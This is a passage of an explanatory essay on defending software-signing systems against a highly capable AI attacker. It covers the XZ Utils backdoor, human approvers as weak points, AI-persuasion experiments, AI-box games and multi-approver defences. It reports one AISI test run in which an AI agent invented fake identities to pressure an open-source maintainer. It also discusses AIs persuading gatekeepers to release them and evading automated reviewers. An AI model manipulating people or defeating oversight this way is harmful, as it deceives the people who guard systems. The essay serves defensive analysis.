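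But encryption greatly reduces what the defender has to protect. Alice and Bob no longer have to secure every cable and router between them, because even if AIvan controls the whole network, AIvan can only delay or block their messages. They can concentrate on two computers and the keys. If each computer does very little and runs verified software, the defender has combined a mathematical limit with a system small enough to prove correct, and AIvan's best remaining target may be Alice or Bob themselves.

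## The people who run the system

The company that signs software updates could run a verified program on flawless hardware and still sign a malicious update. The program is specified to sign any update that two different employees approve. If an attacker talks two employees into approving a malicious one, the program signs it, and the proof that it meets its specification still holds. The attacker may not need the employees to break a rule, because two honest employees can approve an update whose flaw is hidden well enough.

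The trusted computing base is usually defined as hardware, software and tools, but a security claim also depends on the people who can change these. Operators configure the server and decide which accounts belong to employees. Maintainers look after the shared packages in the company's code. Suppliers deliver the processors and run the cloud services. In a software proof, whatever these people do is an input or an assumption. The company could try to add rules for their behavior to the specification, such as "sign only updates that the company would want", but no program could check that.

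### How breaches begin

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, mostly from 2025. Attackers gained initial access by exploiting a software flaw in 31% of cases, making this the most common route for the first time. Phishing accounted for 16%, stolen login details for 13%, and pretexting, where the attacker invents a story to win someone's trust, for 6%.

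So at least 22% of breaches began with somebody deceiving a person, and some of the stolen login details probably came from deception too. People also matter after a breach has begun. Verizon found a human element in 62% of breaches and the involvement of a third party, such as a supplier, in 48%. Stolen or misused login details played a part in 39%, according to *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, from the Center for Internet Security.

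If every program had been proven free of exploitable flaws, attackers would have lost their first way in for at most 31% of these breaches, and many of them would have tried another. Even that 31% is partly due to how operators handle known flaws. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws that attackers were known to be using, and the median fix took 43 days.

These figures show which methods were easiest for attackers in 2025, most of whom wanted money. They leave out breaches that nobody noticed, and they don't measure how easily a superintelligence could deceive a well-prepared employee.

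### Two years of patience

XZ Utils is a set of open-source compression tools that many versions of Linux include. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him small, harmless improvements in October 2021. The following spring, two other people complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and soon pressed Collin to hand the project over to a new maintainer. He answered that he had long-term mental health problems. The complainers were probably fake identities created to help Tan.

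By the end of 2022 Tan was a co-maintainer and could change the code directly, without anyone's approval (The Intercept, 2024). In 2023 Tan arranged to receive the bug reports from Google's fuzzing service.

In February 2024, Tan hid a backdoor in files that looked like test data. A script that was in the release package but not in the public source code built the backdoor into the XZ library. On several Linux systems, the software that accepts remote logins loads this library, so the attacker could have run any command on those machines without logging in.

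Andres Freund, who describes himself as "*not* a security researcher", noticed that logins on his Debian machines were using a lot of processor time. With the backdoor installed, a failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. A memory-checking tool also reported errors. On 29 March, five weeks after the first infected release, he published his findings in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). Few Linux systems had adopted the infected code by then, mostly pre-release versions.

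A proof about XZ would have helped only if it covered the exact file that people installed. A script in the release package added the backdoor only when someone was building a Debian or RPM package for 64-bit x86 Linux. Anyone who compiled the public source code and verified the result would have verified a program without the backdoor. Comparing the release package with the public code would have revealed the script, but developers routinely add generated files to such packages, so an extra file didn't look suspicious.

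Tan spent over two years on a single project. An AI could run hundreds of such campaigns at once and write the emails for every fake identity. In one of 122 test runs that UK AISI describes, an AI agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. A better programmer than Tan might also have avoided the half-second delay that led Freund to the backdoor.

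### How persuasive AI already is

The best evidence on whether AI can persuade people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner, and rated it again. They were randomly assigned an AI or a human persuader and weren't told which. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

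The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift they caused beyond the control, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
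| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Most of the debaters came back for a second round after practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place. They still trailed it by 4.1 points. The researchers then made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as a debater, with roughly 55 words per message instead of 294 and a wait of about 92 seconds. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

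The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when slowed down. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell when a partner was making things up.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control, they increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

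### From a donation to a broken rule

Giving away part of an unexpected pound is legal, cheap and kind, but an employee who approves an unchecked update may lose their job. The employee also knows that attackers try to trick approvers, and can phone a colleague before deciding. The participants had signed up for paid conversations with strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues call the donation low-stakes. An AI that raises three times as much money isn't necessarily three times as likely to get an update approved.

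But an attacker can also try to change what the approver believes, for instance by convincing them that a colleague has already tested the update. Of the people who began by opposing the proposal they discussed, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans. Those people were judging a policy proposal, which is a matter of opinion, whereas an approver can look up whether anybody ran the tests.

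The AI's effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. This does little to protect a company whose attacker needs only one click during the conversation. It would matter more to an attacker like Tan, who had to keep someone's trust for years, although such an attacker can keep talking to that person.

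As an easy precaution, the company can remove free text from the approval page and forbid approvers to chat with whoever submitted an update. In the experiment with the slowed-down AI, limits of this kind reduced current AI to the level of expert humans. A superintelligence might choose its 55 words much better, so the experiment doesn't establish how much such limits would help against one.

### Are there things nobody can be talked into?

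More than a decade ago, Yudkowsky played an AI that tried to persuade a human gatekeeper to release it, and he often won. *levels of superpersuasion* objects that the gatekeepers knew they were emailing Yudkowsky and not guarding a dangerous machine. Prisoners generally can't talk their way out of real prisons, which is good evidence that guards can resist persuasion by other humans when that is their job, but no prison has held anyone far more intelligent than every guard.

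*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* suggests, plausibly, that a powerful AI could probably convince most people of something slightly crazy, such as that a trusted adviser is secretly working against them, but probably not that 1 + 1 = 3. The signing company would probably be even easier to convince that an urgent update is genuine, because that claim isn't crazy at all.

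People also react to attacks in a way that software doesn't. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* describes a friend's objection that humans adapt to new tricks, and even to strange events they can't explain. It replies that some historical figures took over countries despite such resistance, and that an AI could pick several people to act for it. In the case of the signing server, a suspicious employee may warn the others, but an attacker who can choose whom to approach will avoid the suspicious ones.

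### Three approvers

Vermeer and Heitzenrater, who proposed building defences on physical and mathematical limits, describe people as side channels that let an attacker bypass a security protocol. They hypothesise that an AI can never be sure of persuading someone and risks detection if it relies on persuasion. They therefore recommend requiring several people to authorise an action, or dividing a secret among them.

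Suppose the company requires three approvals, and an attacker can persuade each approver with probability 0.3. If the approvers decide independently, all three yield with probability

$$0.3^3 = 0.027,$$

or 2.7% of the time. In the other 97.3% of attempts, somebody refuses and may report it.

Reports of refused attempts limit how many times an attacker can try, as monitoring does in a layered defence. Without them, an attacker who makes 25 separate attempts succeeds about half the time. If half of all refused attempts lead to a report that ends the campaign, the attacker's chance of success falls to about 5%.

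To divide a secret key $k$ among three people, the company gives two of them random strings $s_1$ and $s_2$ of the same length as the key, and gives the third

$$s_3 = k \oplus s_1 \oplus s_2.$$

Combining all three strings gives back $k$, but any two reveal nothing about it, for the same reason that a one-time pad is secure. However, the company loses the key if any one person loses their string. Other schemes let any three of five people recover the key, which is safer against accidents but easier to attack. If each of the five independently gives in with probability 0.3, at least three give in 16% of the time.

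The 2.7% also depends on the approvers being independent of one another, which they may not be, just as layers of software may not be. In the table, an approver chosen at random still yields 30% of the time in every row except the third, where each approver sees the earlier decisions.

| How the approvers decide | Chance that all three yield |
|---|---|
| Independently | 2.7% |
| Under deadline pressure on half of all days, when each yields with probability 55% instead of 5% | 8.3% |
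| One after another, with probabilities of 30%, then 60%, then 80% as approvals accumulate | 14.4% |
| From a shared source that deceives everyone in 20% of attempts; otherwise each yields with probability 12.5% | 20.2% |

An attacker who can tell which days have deadline pressure will wait for one, which raises the second figure from 8.3% to 16.6%. A shared bonus for releasing updates on time could have the same effect as a deadline.

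Shared information is probably the greater danger with AI. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* gives the example of a lie confirmed by six sources that all trace back to the same AI. Three approvers might each carefully check a different source and all be wrong. The company can reduce this risk by hiding approvers' decisions from each other and giving each a different thing to check first-hand. One approver could rebuild the update from source code on a separate machine and compare the result with the file awaiting signature. Persuasion can't make two different files match, though the attacker could still persuade the approver to ignore the difference.

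All these calculations assume a moderate chance of persuading one person. If a superintelligence could raise that chance to 0.9, it would persuade all three independent approvers 73% of the time. Vermeer and Heitzenrater's hypothesis is reasonable for attackers about as persuasive as today's AI, but nobody has measured how well a trained approver would resist a much more persuasive attacker.

### Taking people out of the loop

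If people are so easy to deceive, the company could let software approve the updates. *I'm Sorry Dave (2025)*, which applies the methods of personnel security to AI, points out that an AI system doesn't complain about its work-life balance or act on a grievance against its manager. An AI system also can't be blackmailed over an affair.

Automation replaces the approvers with more software, which the company must then secure. A simple rule, such as "sign if two separate rebuilds produce the same file", might be small enough to verify. It would stop a tampered release package but not a backdoor in the source code. Judging whether new code is malicious would require something like an AI reviewer, and nobody has a full specification for one.

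An attacker can also obtain a copy of an AI reviewer, or a similar model, and practise on it in private until an argument works, which it can't do with an employee. If the company uses three copies of the same model and shows them the same text, whatever fools one will probably fool all three, so the chance of a bad approval stays near 30% instead of falling to 2.7%.

Removing people would also remove the kind of curiosity that exposed the XZ backdoor. Andres Freund found it by investigating a half-second delay, which no rule required him to do.

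The system always needs some people to write the approval rules, repair the software and decide what to do when the software wrongly blocks an urgent fix. Having fewer people gives the attacker fewer targets, but each of them has more power.

The company can get some of the benefits of both by requiring automatic checks as well as three human approvals, and by letting any employee stop a release. If the checks wrongly pass a malicious update 10% of the time, independently of the approvers, the attacker's chance of success falls from 2.7% to 0.27%. An attacker who persuades one employee to stop a release causes only a delay. Changes to the checks would need the same protection as the updates, or the attacker could persuade whoever maintains the checks to switch them off.
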